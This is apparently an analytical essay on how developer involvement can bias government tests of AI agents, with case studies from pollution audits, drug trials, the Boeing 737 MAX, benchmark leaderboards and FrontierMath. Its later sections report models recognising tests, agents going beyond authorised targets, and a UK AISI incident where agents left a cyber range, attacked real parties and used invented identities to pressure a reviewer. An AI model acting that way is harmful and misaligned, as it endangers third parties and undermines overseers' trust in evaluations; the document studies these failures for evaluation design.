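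Someone has to choose the group, and a government or developer could pick a friendly one. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge this problem and discuss letting voters decide, through party platforms or vouchers that citizens assign to groups. That seems too elaborate for a software test. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects more broadly that their plan underestimates the subtle ways interest groups exert influence. For example, a safety group might exaggerate dangers to attract donors. If the benchmark were classified, the group would also need people with security clearances, which would rule out most candidates. Even so, one well-chosen outsider with access to the list of changes would make it much harder for a developer to win a concession unnoticed.

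### What would count as capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that people allege capture far too easily. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new railway commission. Olney wrote that such a commission would tend to take the railways' view more as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the commission was captured, but it is only a prediction by someone with an interest in the matter.

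Carpenter and Moss define capture as a process in which the industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should therefore:

- state what the public interest required, in a form that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
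- show that the industry wanted the change and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

It isn't enough that the industry came out ahead. Almost any policy benefits someone, so a search for winners will nearly always find one.

In a joint test, the institute's first plan could serve as a statement of the public interest, if the institute wrote it before hearing from the developer. Suppose the plan for the invoice agent included attachments, but the institute removed them at the developer's request, over the objections of its own experts. If a second team with no stake in the result then found that attachments fooled the agent 40% of the time, compared with 2% for email text, that would be strong evidence of bias in one test. If the same thing happened in eight of twelve tests, and the developers' messages showed that they understood the effect of their requests, it would meet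 Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture.

Other findings would count against it. The institute might reject most requests that would make the product look better, or accept as many changes that lower scores as changes that raise them. Independent teams might test the same versions and get similar results, and blunt findings might remain from the first draft through to publication. Meetings, shared careers and secrecy are good reasons to investigate, but they don't prove anything either way. The "red lines" that companies sent back on the White House framework show that industry acted, but they don't show that policy changed.

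The requirement of intent is debatable, because a developer that overwhelms testers by being thorough, or wins them over by being likeable, may not mean to weaken the test. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some capture because they think false accusations are currently the bigger problem. That is sensible for scholars who want to blame an agency's failures on capture, but an institute that only wants accurate scores doesn't need to prove intent before it limits the developer's objections or brings in a second team.

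Carpenter and Moss also separate weak capture, where industry influence leaves regulation less beneficial but still better for the public than none, from strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system. A joint test that missed the attachments but led the developer to fix two other flaws would probably be weak capture. It could become strong capture if customers took the test as a government endorsement and stopped checking the agent's payments themselves.

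## Studies of conflicted testing in pollution control, medicine and aviation

If the theories of capture are right, testers who depend on a company should go easier on it. Economists checked this in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, by changing who chose and paid the auditors who measure factories' pollution. They decided at random which factories got the new rules, so their experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than anything available on drug studies or aircraft.

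### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the usual system, each factory in the study's category hires and pays a private audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the factory and the state regulator. An auditor who reports too much pollution can expect to lose the customer. As safeguards, the court barred audit firms from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who file false reports.

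Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Before it began, regulators, auditors and factories all told them that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

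The trial covered all 473 eligible factories in two heavily polluted regions. The researchers left 240 of them under the old rules and changed four things for the other 233:

- The researchers picked the auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, whatever the readings were.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
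- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of factories still audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported dust in chimney gases above the legal limit at 7% of these factories, while the colleges found it above the limit at 59%. Almost three quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell just below the limit, compared with about a fifth of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

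The new rules cut these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Factories also polluted less once their auditors reported more accurately. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limit, so those slightly above it had little reason to clean up. The size of the reduction is less certain than the effect on false reports. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account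 for part of it, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. However, the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the factories under the new rules when accuracy bonuses began in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses mattered, but the researchers didn't randomise the bonuses separately. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without random assignment, a factory could still shop around for a lenient auditor, and without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and make up the readings. Anyone who proposes to pay AI auditors from a common pool is adopting only one of the four changes and can't assume it will have the effect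 of all four.

The most obvious problem in Gujarat was that factories paid their auditors. AI developers don't generally pay the government staff who test their agents, so a tester at UK AISI doesn't lose a fee when Anthropic dislikes a report. The choice of tester is more similar. A factory could drop a strict auditor, and a developer can decline the next test, though the institute would then lose access rather than income.

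The re-checks would be harder to copy in agent testing. Pollution is a physical quantity, so two competent teams that sample the same pipe in the same week should get similar readings. An agent's results can vary widely with the scaffold or token cap, so a developer could blame any embarrassing difference between two teams' results on the set-up. A second team would need the same version of the model and an agreed set-up before a difference meant much.

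Factories also knew the date of each audit in advance, so they could turn on their filters or run their boilers less that day. An AI developer could similarly give testers a more cautious version of its agent than customers will get. The colleges' surprise visits dealt with this problem in Gujarat. Testers of an agent could do the nearest equivalent by signing up as ordinary customers after the launch and rerunning some of the test cases.

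### Company-sponsored drug studies

The auditors in Gujarat seem to have invented readings. Evidence from medicine suggests that results can favour a company even when nobody invents data. In 2017 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* by Lundh and four colleagues. It combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

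Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

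Sponsors weren't randomly assigned, so bias isn't the only possible explanation. A company might pay for large trials only when it already has good reason to think a drug works, and its studies would then come out better even if it never interfered. But the review also found that conclusions agreed with the study's own results less often in sponsored studies (a ratio of 0.83). That is harder to explain this way, because testing a better drug shouldn't make a study's conclusions fit its results less well.

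The reviewers also looked for standard flaws in method, such as poor randomisation or patients dropping out, and found no more of them in the sponsored studies. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who got which treatment. Cochrane concludes that standard checks can't explain the bias. According to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), the reviewers think sponsors may influence a study through its question, design, conduct and analysis, and through selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions.

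A company can do most of this without falsifying any data. If it compares a new painkiller with a low dose of an old one, the new drug will look better than it should, even if the company randomises the patients properly, keeps everyone blind to the treatment and reports every number correctly. The review can't rule out fraud, though, since invented data can also pass a standard check.

A joint test of the invoice agent could go wrong in the same way if the agent's maker persuaded the institute to leave out attachments. An expert reviewing the methods would find nothing wrong unless they also knew which test cases the institute had considered and dropped. Microsoft's plan to develop datasets and workflows with CAISI gives a developer this kind of influence over test design, though the plan doesn't show that Microsoft has used that influence to make its products look better.

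Drug companies often have more control over their studies than AI developers have over joint tests with government. A sponsor may pay for a study, run it, analyse the data and decide whether to publish, while an AI institute usually employs the people who run its tests. Sponsored drug studies are therefore more like the tests that developers run themselves and report in system cards. Joint tests might be less biased, but the review's headline figures don't show how much less.

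These figures are also hard to apply to safety tests, because a government institute mostly wants to know what harm an agent could do, and the review has very little evidence on harms. Only four papers compared how sponsored and other studies reported harms. In these, sponsored studies were 1.37 times as likely to report favourable results, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so they might be about a third less likely to do so, or nearly three times as likely.

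### The Boeing 737 MAX

American law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate some aircraft certification work to qualified people outside the agency, including a manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, selected employees checked on the FAA's behalf whether designs met its rules, while still working for the company.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Its new software, MCAS, could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the pilots lost control. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

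The FAA lacked much of the information it needed about MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, describes how MCAS changed from fairly mild to much more aggressive during certification. Boeing didn't update all of the certification documents to match. The description of MCAS was also removed from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA board that judges pilots' training needs didn't fully know about the system. The FAA knew too little about the software to judge for itself whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

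*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) draws on an 18-month investigation by the committee's Democratic majority staff, who received about 600,000 pages of records. It describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS flight-control software activated by mistake, a delay the pilot found "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing didn't tell the FAA about the test, and no rule required it to.

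The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA didn't always tell it what they knew either. In 2013 one of them agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an older system, which would avoid stricter certification and more pilot training. In 2016 one raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly and faulty sensor data, but these concerns didn't reach the FAA. Both problems later contributed to the crashes.

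The FAA's main problem was therefore what went untested, rather than a false test result. Its own test pilots flew with MCAS, but its rules didn't require anyone to test the software with a mechanical fault and a human error at the same time. FAA inspectors also accepted the assumption that an MCAS failure would look like a fault pilots had trained for. If they had known about the ten-second response, they would have had a good reason to test that assumption.

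### Was delegation to blame?

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blames "regulatory capture". Its staff cite several career FAA officials who documented cases in which managers, at Boeing's request, overruled the agency's experts on the safety of Boeing designs. This comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture than most allegations do, because the company got what it asked for over the experts' objections. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry.

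In the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), a committee of aviation experts appointed by the transport secretary judged the FAA much more favorably. They found that the FAA had followed its process and had chosen an appropriate level of involvement in each part of the work. Of the 93 plans that made up the certification, the FAA at first kept 58 and judged 35 suitable for Boeing to manage. It handed over the flight controls, including MCAS, only after reviewing the design for several years. If that account is right, the FAA's own engineers had years to spot the danger, and keeping all the work inside the agency might not have prevented the crashes.

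Delegation also brings in expertise that a regulator would struggle to hire. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, most of the world's aviation authorities delegate for this reason, and even extensive delegation can be safe if the regulator stays closely involved. The FAA did not stay closely involved in this case. Its office for overseeing Boeing had too few specialists, some of whom knew little about key parts of the aircraft, and it had to do certification work as well as supervise Boeing's. The reviewers also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

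Defenders of delegation can point to a very good safety record. The special committee reports that deaths on American airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in the 1996 fiscal year to 0.6 in 2019, and warns that dismantling the system could put this progress at risk. Both MAX crashes happened in the 2019 fiscal year, but the figure evidently excludes the 346 deaths because the airlines were foreign, even though the FAA had certified the aircraft. Better training, technology and procedures also explain part of the decline. The record is still hard to reconcile with the idea that delegation usually produces dangerous aircraft. The committee's verdict should carry less weight on the question of blame, since its task was to improve the process and it had no mandate to find fault.

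### How the rules changed after the crashes

Congress kept delegation, in which a manufacturer's employees act for the FAA, but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS, and it requires the FAA to approve each employee who acts on the agency's behalf.

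In February 2021, the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), reported that the FAA hadn't fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the set-up at Boeing still didn't give the employees acting for the FAA enough independence. The OIG wanted stronger oversight than the FAA had already put in place, according to Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. The FAA accepted all 14 of the OIG's recommendations. The OIG lists two as still open, including one to update the rule on adding new technology to old designs. The FAA (2022) also published a plan for acting on the special committee's advice, with a section on delegation.

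Boeing seems to have influenced a government test while the FAA was deciding whether the 737 MAX could fly again. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, who had been hearing from whistleblowers since April 2019, found that the company "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots react when MCAS fails. These tests resemble a joint test of an AI agent more closely than anything in the original certification does, because a government agency ran them, the manufacturer was involved, and fast reaction times would help get its product back on the market. The finding also suggests that publicity can't be relied on to keep a test honest, since few products have been under closer scrutiny.

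The closest parallel between the 737 MAX case and AI testing is that the developer holds information the government needs. An AI developer knows about its agent's near misses, internal test results and late design changes, and government testers depend on the developer to share them. Late changes are already a problem in AI testing. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after UK AISI had broken them, and the institute never completed a valid test of the final version.

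Delegation itself has no close equivalent in AI, because developers' employees don't sign off government tests on an institute's behalf. Airlines can't fly an aircraft without a certificate, so the FAA could have refused to certify the MAX until Boeing answered its questions. The American and British testing institutes have no such power and rely on voluntary agreements. This makes it easier for an AI developer to withhold information, but the developer may also have less reason to, because a bad test result doesn't automatically stop a launch.

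### The limits of these comparisons

No one appears to have run a trial like the one in Gujarat on government tests of AI, randomly varying how much the developer takes part and comparing the results. The size of any bias in those tests is therefore unknown, and figures from other fields can't be used to estimate it. Those figures don't show that developers' involvement makes a favourable result 1.27 times as likely, or that independent re-checks would remove 80% of false passes.

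The Gujarat and Boeing cases are also weak evidence of how often conflicted tests go wrong. The Gujarat researchers studied an audit system that everyone involved already distrusted, and investigators studied the 737 MAX because two had crashed. An aircraft that a manufacturer's employees helped to certify and that then flew safely would not prompt a similar investigation. The drug review covers ordinary studies as well as scandals, so it is a better guide to what usually happens, but it can't separate the effect of sponsorship from differences between the products as cleanly as a randomised trial could.

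In all these cases, the company wanted its product to look clean, safe or effective. An AI developer usually wants that too, but under the executive order some may prefer a high score for hacking ability. Such a developer might help testers get the best performance from its model, and any bias would then make the model look more dangerous than it is.

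## How the choice of tasks and setup changes an agent's result

Suppose that in a government test the invoice agent pays a fraudster in 30% of long tasks, such as clearing a month of unpaid bills, and in 2% of short ones, such as paying a single invoice. The institute's limit for such failures is 10% of all tasks. If half the tasks in the suite are long, the agent's overall failure rate is 16%, and it fails. If one task in ten is long, the same agent has a rate of 4.8% and passes, even though nobody has lied in either test.

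Both suites are easy to defend. The developer can point out that most customers use the agent for single invoices. The institute can reply that long tasks are the dangerous ones, and that customers will hand over more of them as they come to trust the agent. The agent passes if fewer than about 29% of the tasks are long, so the developer doesn't need the institute to accept its exact mix of tasks. The institute could avoid most of the problem by publishing separate rates for short and long tasks, because each customer could then weight them to match its own use.

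Real tasks also differ a great deal. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a trial in which three open models attempted the same 642 programming tasks with three scaffolds. The task accounted for 32% of the variation in success and failure, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. Models further apart in ability would account for more of the variation, but a developer that could influence only one part of such a test would probably gain the most by influencing the tasks.

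### Testing many versions and publishing one

Chatbot Arena is a website where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer, and its leaderboard ranks models by these votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers had privately tested many unreleased versions and could publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025.

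Developers routinely compare versions of an agent, but the best score in a batch is usually partly due to luck. Suppose the invoice agent has a true failure rate of 10%, and its maker runs the same version on ten separate sets of 100 tasks. On average, the best of the ten runs will show between five and six failures, even though the agent hasn't improved.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to the real leaderboard to see how much luck matters. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

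LMArena, the company behind the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap between their scores was statistical noise. That is true, but a developer benefits from that noise when it publishes only the better score. LMArena argued more convincingly that the advantage is small. It estimated that testing 50 versions would raise the best score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would disappear as new users voted. It also said that any developer could test several versions.

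The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still let developers see the results of private tests, but the site marks a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release. A government test before release doesn't keep collecting new votes, so a lucky score would stand unless the institute tested again.

### Scoring errors

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) checked ten popular agent benchmarks against a list of good practices. In seven, an agent could pass some tasks without the skill they were meant to measure, or fail them despite having it. Seven had scoring methods that could misjudge the outcome. For example, the customer-service benchmark τ-bench includes impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and counts the agent as successful if it leaves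 the booking unchanged. An agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks, higher than an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Errors in benchmarks have lowered some agents' scores and raised others. OSWorld tests whether agents can use a computer, and changes to websites had broken 13 of its 46 browser tasks. This lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points. In the hacking benchmark CVE-Bench, the scorer credited agents with one kind of database attack if a certain command appeared in the log, even if the command never ran. Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated performance by 32.5%.

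In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two AI models judged every run, and two groups of people checked 104 of them. About 15% of the runs had been wrongly recorded as failures (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). In most of these, the scorer had rejected a valid result, and in the rest the task was broken. The rate varied from none of 24 runs on one benchmark to more than a fifth on two others. The researchers looked only at recorded failures, so they couldn't measure how often agents passed when they should have failed.

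If about one recorded failure in seven is a mistake, a developer that appeals against its agent's failures will often be right, and an institute has good reason to consider those appeals. But they would probably leave undeserved passes, like those of the do-nothing agent, uncorrected. In a hacking test, where a wrongly recorded failure makes the model look harmless, the developer may prefer not to appeal.

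### Scaffold, time and number of attempts

Programming tests provide the most evidence on scaffolds. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix 500 real software problems, and *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compares entries on its leaderboard that used the same model with different scaffolds. The median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 problems, depending on which of nine scaffolds it used. Some of the variation is probably due to how hard each team worked on its entry. Repeat entries with the same model and scaffold also differed, by a median of 5.4 points.

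*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Grok 4 scored 14 to 16 points higher on SWE-bench Verified with a scaffold from its maker, xAI, than with a standard one. On the related SWE-bench Pro, six leading models using a standard scaffold scored within 4.9 points of one another, so a gain of that size could move a model from last place to first. Developers sometimes supply part of the setup for government tests too, as OpenAI did when it built special configurations for UK AISI in 2025.

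*Position* (2026) reports that a company made more than 200,000 runs of SWE-bench and found that, even with the same scaffold, the agent's computing resources and the random seed noticeably changed the pass rate.

The scaffold sometimes has little effect. In the trial with 642 programming tasks, it made little difference to the success rates of two models, though the third did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse with one scaffold than with the others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similarly the same models rank under different scaffolds, with higher scores for closer agreement. The score was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, although the second figure is very uncertain. An institute therefore has to try at least two scaffolds to find out how much its own test depends on the scaffold.

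Limits on time and money can also change which agent scores highest. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a cybersecurity benchmark, success rates rose substantially when the time limit went from 30 to 60 minutes per task, and rose less when it went from 60 to 90. A second attempt, after feedback on the first, added 5 to 7 points. Claude Opus 4.5 did poorly under a tight spending limit because its tokens were expensive, but it could get the best results with a large enough budget. A limit of a few dollars per task therefore favours cheap models, even though it seems neutral.

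Token caps matter most on long tasks. AISI reports that no model could finish its 20-hour simulated attack on a company network with a budget below 30 million tokens. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, about 8% of the institute's hacking tasks were solved only by agents with more than 10 million tokens. A cap also affects some models more than others. In an international exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit the cap in about 81% of its failures on a hacking benchmark and another in 19%, though a higher cap would have helped the first model very little.

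It is hard to know when a computing budget is big enough. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each time the testers multiplied the budget by a given factor, performance rose by a roughly constant amount, and they saw no plateau. A developer that wants its model to look weak at hacking may therefore only need to accept a low cap that the institute chose to save money.

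Getting a model's best performance can be expensive even when the task is short. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave ten problems to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in October. The model solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a scaffold using the same model, solved nine for $1,888. An honest report on GPT-6 Astra's abilities could include either score.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains several hundred very difficult mathematics problems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on it, compared with about 2% for earlier models. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the answers.

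Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement in FrontierMath, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch AI then named OpenAI as its partner but didn't mention who owned the problems or who could see them. In January 2025 a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the arrangement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it.

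Epoch AI replied in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for a planned holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions it would not receive. Epoch AI could test any company's model on the benchmark and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open with its contributors. In a comment on the LessWrong post, it added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the material.

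A verbal promise was weak protection for a test that could help sell a product. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported the o3 score accurately, but wrote that Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

Later tests give little reason to suspect that OpenAI trained on the answers. OpenAI also funded Tier 4, a harder set of problems, of which it could see 28 while Epoch AI withheld 20. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the visible problems and 50% of the hidden ones, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. If OpenAI had trained on the answers, the model should have done better on the visible problems. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro again did better on the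 hidden Tier 4 problems, but on the easier tiers it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. The hidden Tier 4 problems may have been easier, and these results don't establish how o3 got its score.

OpenAI ran the o3 test itself, and Epoch AI's own results differed from OpenAI's. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, more computing power, or an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. Any of these differences in setup or tasks could change the result without anyone cheating.

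Models have since largely solved FrontierMath. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The argument about o3 therefore no longer matters much for judging what AI can do in mathematics, but it remains a clear case of a developer that paid for a test, held most of the answers and controlled when the public found out. The holdout set has also done more to address the suspicion than any assurance from either organisation.

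### Tasks a model has seen, and tests it recognises

Advance knowledge of the tasks is more damaging in AI testing than in most product testing. A carmaker that knows about a crash test in advance can design for it, but it normally has to make the car stronger in that kind of crash. An AI developer can train a model on a test's answers until the model repeats them, and the model may learn nothing else useful.

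Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different mixtures of data and scored them on ArenaHard, an automated benchmark that resembles Chatbot Arena. When Arena data made up 70% of the mixture instead of none, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other kinds of task. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI model as the judge, so it shows nothing about votes from real users. This is a fair defence of the leaderboard, but a government test may well be a fixed list of tasks with an automatic scorer, like ArenaHard.

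A developer can also contaminate a test by accident if the tasks are on the web and end up in its training data. Dong and colleagues warn that companies may reuse logs from old tests in training, and that an agent with web access can look up the answers during a test. A test's designers can contaminate it too. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a finding that one of τ-bench's official scaffolds gives the agent worked examples that overlap with the test.

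A model may also recognise that it is being tested, for example because every email in a fake inbox arrived in the same minute. If the invoice agent is more careful in the test than it would be with a customer's money, its score will be too high. UK AISI has reported that GPT-5.6 sometimes recognised that it was in a test. Hiding the tasks from the developer doesn't solve this, because a model can recognise an artificial environment even when the task is new. Testers need more realistic environments and, where the developer allows it, access to the model's reasoning. A developer that helps build the fake inbox could make the problem worse by training its agent in similar ones.

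After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards customers get, did so 48% of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. This may well be a real improvement, but the rate could also have dropped because Astra was trained on similar tasks or had learned to recognise the test. Outsiders with new tasks and a different environment would have a better chance of telling these explanations apart.

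### Hidden tasks, random draws and fixed suites

In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that tests models on hidden data. Under its road map (NIST, 2026), organisations supply datasets that nobody else can access, each with a task to perform on it. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them in a sequestered environment, then publishes each model's name and scores with margins of error.

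NIST's platform is still very small, and it started with three tests and results from one model. NIST describes the first tasks as image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. According to its *AITE FAQ*, people shouldn't expect similar performance on other tasks. Anyone who accepts the rules can supply data for a test or enter a model. A company that did both for the same test would know the answers, so NIST would have to keep the two roles apart.

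Keeping tasks secret makes mistakes in them harder to find. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that a new version of FrontierMath, released in June 2026, dealt with errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12. Expert mathematicians had checked the originals, but few outsiders could see them. Hidden tasks are also hard to reuse, because testing a closed model usually means sending them to its developer's computers. The institute must then either trust the developer not to keep them or write new ones.

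A random draw stops both sides from picking favourable tasks, but they can still argue over what goes into the pool. Small draws also vary a lot. If half the tasks in a large pool are long, a random draw of 20 will contain between 6 and 14 long ones about 96% of the time. Across that range, the invoice agent's expected failure rate would vary from about 10% to about 22%. The institute can fix this by deciding in advance how many tasks of each kind to draw. The main drawback of using a large pool is that the institute has to build several times as many tasks as it uses, and each agent task may need its own working environment.

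Another option is to fix the whole suite beforehand. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 unsolved mathematics problems and gave each of five AI models the same scaffold and a budget of $300 per problem. They reported every result. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and the other models solved none. They point out that companies announce AI's successes and rarely its failures, so nobody knows the success rate. Running one model on the full suite could cost up to $20,400, which a government institute could probably afford. But a fixed suite prevents testers from following up unexpected findings. CAISI broke into ChatGPT Agent by combining flaws it discovered along the way, and no list written in advance would have included that attack. An institute could use a fixed suite to decide whether an agent passes, set aside time for improvised attacks, and report the two sets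 of results separately.

Publishing every run prevents anyone from reporting only the best one. First Proof tested five systems on ten problems in October and released the problems, the AI solutions, the referees' reports, the costs and the logs. Grading took 30 experts two days, and the project can't safely reuse the published problems. A government institute that tests for fraud or hacking could publish the outcome of each run without the transcripts. But it can only publish the runs it knows about, and a developer with a copy of the tasks could rehearse in private and submit the version that did best. Full publication therefore works much better when the tasks are also secret.

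## Government institutes that design their own tests

A government institute that writes its own test tasks can hide them from developers and decide for itself what to publish. UK AISI mostly works this way, although it still needs developers to supply the models. In July 2026, one of its tests went badly wrong, and the institute published a detailed account.

### UK AISI's test of July 2026

UK AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine exercise to compare an existing range with a new one. Testers ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. Each agent had to break into the network and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

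The testers deliberately made the conditions permissive. They gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. They also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. Developers allow AISI to do this as a trusted partner. AISI describes both choices as common practice in tests of the most capable models.

The test began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They then searched the records of all 122 runs and found that in ten of them, agents had left the simulated network and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to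 get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure a human reviewer, who rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, but these counts are a poor way to compare the two models because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public. Without that token, GPT-5.6 Sol might have stayed in bounds or found another way out.

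AISI's own design also contributed. The testers hadn't told the agents what internet use was allowed or instructed them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its scope, though agents also misbehaved in runs where the prompt was correct. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had some warning, since on 21 July, four days before the test began, it published a finding that agents had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations.

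A developer's engineers might have spotted the faulty prompt, which is a real cost of designing tests without them.

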